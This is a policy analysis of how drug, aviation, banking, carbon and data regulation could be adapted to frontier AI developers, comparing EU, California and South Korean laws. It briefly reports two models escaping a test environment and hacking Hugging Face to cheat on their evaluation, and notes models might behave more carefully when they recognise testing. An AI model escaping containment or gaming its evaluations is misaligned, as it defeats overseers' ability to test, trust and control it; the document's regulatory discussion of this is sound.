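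After the 2026 incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the research group LawAI said that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory reporting, with the power to investigate serious incidents. A broad duty to report would produce many reports of trivial events, and officials could miss the important ones. But the lack of damage in this example is weak evidence about the model. If the model had entered the same way and happened to stop a US bank's payments for an afternoon, the bank would have had to tell its supervisor within 36 hours.

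## Adapting sector tools to frontier developers

Requiring a developer to report a break-in that caused no harm would be a fairly small change to existing reporting rules. Other sector tools would need much larger changes to reduce frontier risk, and some would need a new law.

### Five questions about a borrowed tool

A legislator who wants to use an old tool on frontier developers can ask:

1. What harm should the tool prevent?
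2. At what point could someone still prevent it?
3. Who controls what happens at that point?
4. What event should trigger the duty, and does it happen early enough?
5. Can the regulator stop the activity or order a correction?

Suppose a regulator requires approval before release, and the harm to be prevented is a stranger using a public model to make a pathogen. The developer can prevent this by not releasing the model, and a planned release triggers the review early enough. The tool works if the regulator can refuse approval.

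The same tool is much less effective when the harm is a model attacking other companies during tests. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. A duty triggered by release comes too late if a model does this before release.

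The table applies the questions to six tools.

| Tool | What transfers | What fails | New power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Evidence of safety before the public can use a product | Harm during training, testing or internal use | Approve training and internal use too |
| Continuing supervision and stress tests | Regular inspections and rehearsed emergencies | No agreed measure of safety like a bank's capital | Inspect developers and order them to shut a model down |
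| Licences for developers | Control over who may train large models | A competent company can still train a dangerous model | Ban unlicensed training above a set size |
| Rationing of computing power | A limit that applies before training | The same amount of computing can be harmless or dangerous | Track large-scale computing and revise the limits |
| Access remedies | Orders to open up something a company controls | Rivals get the access, which may add to the risk | Order access for safety testers |
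| Data rights | Records of training data and orders to delete it | Most dangerous knowledge is not personal data | Order developers to leave out hazardous data |

### An FDA for AI

Approval before release has attracted the most support, including from the heads of some AI companies. Its appeal comes partly from the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of the drug sulfanilamide that contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar system for frontier models, recounts that the company's laboratory had checked the drug's flavour, appearance and fragrance. A rule that only required AI developers to test their models could therefore achieve little, because they could test for the wrong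 things.

The proposal takes most of its details from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training exceeded a large computing threshold:

1. Before training, the developer would estimate how the model's capabilities will grow, agree on security measures and get permission to start.
2. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one.
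3. After training, the developer would carry out the experiments and the regulator would check the results.
4. If the model passed, the regulator would set conditions for its release and for monitoring afterwards.

The process begins before training, so it could cover a model that escapes during tests, which a review at release would miss. But *Certified Safe* notes that a developer could still break the rules by using an unapproved model internally.

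Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, is more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that approval would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. They think better tests and experience with other AI rules could reduce these problems.

An AI product is harder to define than a drug. A drug company asks for approval of a particular substance at particular doses, but an AI developer may offer one model as a chatbot, a coding agent and a component that customers connect to their own tools. A model that is safe in a chat window may not be once someone connects it to a laboratory's ordering system, so the approval would have to specify the tools and safeguards as well as the model.

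#### Weak tests

Current tests may be too weak to support a certificate of safety. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get help with a weapon from a model, and it refuses every time. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate at 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. If the true rate is that high and attackers make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

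1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Real attackers could do better, because they can learn from each refusal. The model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual, which is not a problem when testing drugs.

Supporters of regulation reply that waiting for better tests could mean waiting indefinitely. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. It finds that gathering evidence often requires regulation, and that the rules in all three fields developed unevenly. The FDA's rules also developed unevenly. From 1938 the agency had only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962 Congress extended this to 180 days and required trials to test whether drugs work.

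This is a good argument for mandatory testing now, but a weaker one for certificates. If people trust a certificate based on poor tests, they may take fewer precautions than they would without it. A regulator could start by blocking models that fail a test, without describing the others as safe.

#### Changing models

An approved drug stays the same, but developers update their models and add new tools. The FDA's practice of approving planned changes to medical devices in advance could partly solve this problem. A developer could get permission in advance for routine updates, but would have to repeat the tests after a large amount of further training or before giving the model access to new tools.

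Monitoring after release would also help. Britain marks some new medicines with a black triangle, typically for five years, while the regulator watches them intensively for side effects. Most AI models are on sale for less than five years, so under an equivalent scheme a regulator would need to find problems within days or weeks. The scheme would be little use for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't recall the copies, so such a model probably needs stricter tests before release.

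#### Capture

A regulator that depends on a few developers for information and staff may come to see safety as they do. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft later crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. *Certified Safe* presents aviation as a success, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 until the paper appeared in 2024, but that figure excludes the 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad.

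There are also few experts to hire. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how to implement California's frontier law, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer went to the California agency that receives incident reports. Regulators and developers are recruiting from the same small group, though this doesn't show that any of these people were biased.

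Smakman and Davies recommend that regulators and independent bodies, rather than companies, design the tests. They also favour several institutions that can check each other. For example, Britain's medicines regulator consults an independent commission on complex applications, and the commission reviews those it finds unsatisfactory a second time. They warn against telling a safety regulator to promote innovation too, because this can compromise safety without much public benefit.

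#### Barriers to entry

Approval could also protect large developers from new competitors. If approval costs $5 million per model, it adds 5 percent to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train but doubles the cost of one that took $5 million. Requiring approval only above a high computing threshold would spare the smaller developer, though it could exempt a small model that is unusually dangerous.

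The delay may matter more than the fee. If a review takes six months, an open-weight model from another country could reach the same capabilities before it ends, since the Bank of England estimated that catching up takes four to eight months. The review would then have delayed the approved product without keeping the capability from attackers for much longer. It could still be worthwhile if the regulator used those months to help software companies fix the flaws the model had found.

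### Supervision and licences

The Bank of England runs annual stress tests to check whether the largest financial institutions could survive several severe events at once. Suppose a bank has capital worth 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and losses in the imagined crisis would use up 6 percentage points. The bank would have 6 percent left, so it would pass if the minimum were 5 percent.

An AI developer could face a similar exercise. The regulator might tell it to suppose that thieves copy its best model on the same day that 10,000 customers' agents based on that model start damaging files. The developer would have to show how quickly it could stop the agents. If that took six hours, the regulator could order it to build a faster shutdown system.

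This would test how well the developer is prepared, but not how dangerous its model is. It would also show that the developer cannot switch off the stolen copy, so the only good protection against that part of the scenario is to prevent the theft.

A licence would apply to the developer, so it could cover training and internal use as well as products. The regulator could require good security, trained staff and a tested shutdown plan before a company trained a large model. These conditions would not prove that the model was safe, so the regulator would still have to test it.

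Regulators might also hesitate to revoke a developer's licence, because shutting the developer down could do serious harm if thousands of hospitals and banks relied on its models. The power to suspend new training while existing services continue would be easier to use, so companies would have more reason to take it seriously.

### Limits on computing power

Britain's system of carbon budgets could be adapted to ration computing power, but a national computing budget would restrict harmless and dangerous uses alike. Under the carbon system, Parliament limits the country's emissions for each five-year period, on the advice of an independent committee. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, whereas a developer can use the same amount of computing to forecast the weather or to train a hacking agent.

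A limit on a particular use of computing power makes more sense. On 7 December 2026, a California state senator introduced Senate Bill 27, which would limit how much of their computing power developers can use for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, explains in *RTFB* that it would also set minimum spending on safety and make developers wait before using new models for AI research. The bill addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input.

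Such a limit would be hard to enforce because an inspector would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary product work, and a developer could label an experiment as a product test. A limit on the size of each training run would be easier to check, but it would weaken as methods improved. If developers halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would, after three years, allow a model as capable as one that needed 8 × 10²⁶ when the cap was set.

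### Access for testers and control of training data

An access remedy usually helps a company's rivals, as when the European Commission ordered Meta to let other AI assistants back onto WhatsApp. For frontier risk, it would be better used to give safety testers access to a model before its release. They need more than an ordinary customer's account for some tests, such as examining the model's internal workings or removing its safeguards to see what it can do.

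Data protection authorities can order companies to erase unlawfully used personal data. A new law could give a regulator similar power over hazardous data, such as detailed methods for making a virus more infectious. This would probably work better for biology than for cyberattacks, because few customers need those laboratory methods, but a model that had never learned how software fails would be bad at programming.

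### Developer laws in the EU, California and South Korea

The EU, California and South Korea already place duties directly on frontier developers. All three use computing thresholds, but they can treat the same model differently.

A common approximation for training computation is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens would need:

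6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | At least 10²⁶, plus other conditions |
| Model with 5 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not a frontier model | Safety duties for advanced AI do not apply |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | Assess and reduce risks, and monitor for incidents |
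| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

The model's training compute is five times the EU's threshold and half of California's and South Korea's. In the EU, the developer can still argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing such risk.

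Suppose the developer then spends another 6 × 10²⁵ operations on further training. California counts these too, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and makes the model a frontier model there. In South Korea, this total would meet only the first condition. The model must also use the most advanced AI technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

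California also distinguishes between developers by revenue. Any developer of a frontier model must publish some information when it releases one, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a full safety framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law covers companies that have "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, so a company is covered even if it has not released the model.

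Computing thresholds are easy to check but are an imperfect guide to danger. Through distillation, a small model trained on a much larger model's answers can gain many of the same abilities with far less computing.

#### Enforcement so far

The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million. On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern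 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission may not find out about a problem in time to use those powers. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU and Californian laws that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report.

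South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Even the maximum fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, so the law's effect depends largely on whether companies obey the ministry's orders to correct problems.

California relies mainly on disclosure, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, which could become outdated quickly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the right-leaning American think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

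But SB 53 does poorly on the fifth question. The attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its published commitments or fails to report an incident, but the law does not let the state order a dangerous model offline. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended adding that power, along with state safety standards, independent tests during training and authority to limit recursive self-improvement. The state had already passed laws to recognise independent organisations that assess AI and to register AI auditors.

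Assembly Bill 1, introduced on the same day as Senate Bill 27, would put many of these recommendations into law. Mowshowitz reports that the bill would place independent evaluators inside frontier developers and lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. The model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would then count as a frontier model in California too. Neither bill had become law when he wrote on 8 December.

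### Which institution should do the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States. It found that public bodies do more of the work themselves when failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, and checks are costly or involve sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies oversee the auditors.

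Frontier models resemble aircraft more than radio devices in these respects. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests and leave many security and management audits to private firms. Their evidence shows what is common practice, but they did not measure which systems worked best. They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU may need hundreds of staff for the work. Stan reported in July that the EU's evaluation unit had 36.

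A government could choose among three arrangements.

Extending a sector regulator would probably be the quickest option, because a bank supervisor or device regulator already has inspectors, lawyers and contact with the companies that use AI. It would work best if most serious incidents came from how hospitals, banks and other organisations used their models, but would be a poor choice if most began during training or testing at a developer. A government could check this by tracing each incident to its cause.

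**A single specialist agency** could follow a model from training to release without waiting for a medical claim or a data breach. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, analysed a proposed ballot measure to create an independent California AI Safety Commission. The case for such an agency would be strong if frontier developers caused many incidents that no existing regulator had authority to investigate. But a new agency takes time to recruit staff, and one that oversees only a few companies may be especially vulnerable to capture.

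**Technical evaluators could work with an existing enforcer.** Britain's AI Security Institute has no enforcement powers, but Parliament could require developers to give it access and let an established regulator, such as Ofcom, act on its findings. This would combine scarce technical skill with experience of investigations and fines. It would work badly if the evaluators found a dangerous ability and the enforcer's lawyers took months to decide whether the law covered it.

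The time between a finding and a correction would be good evidence for or against this third arrangement. If the enforcer acted on most serious findings within days, there would be little reason to build a new agency. This arrangement seems the best place to start for a country that already has capable public evaluators. The law should set a deadline, such as 72 hours, for the enforcer to act on an urgent finding or explain to the evaluators why it will not.
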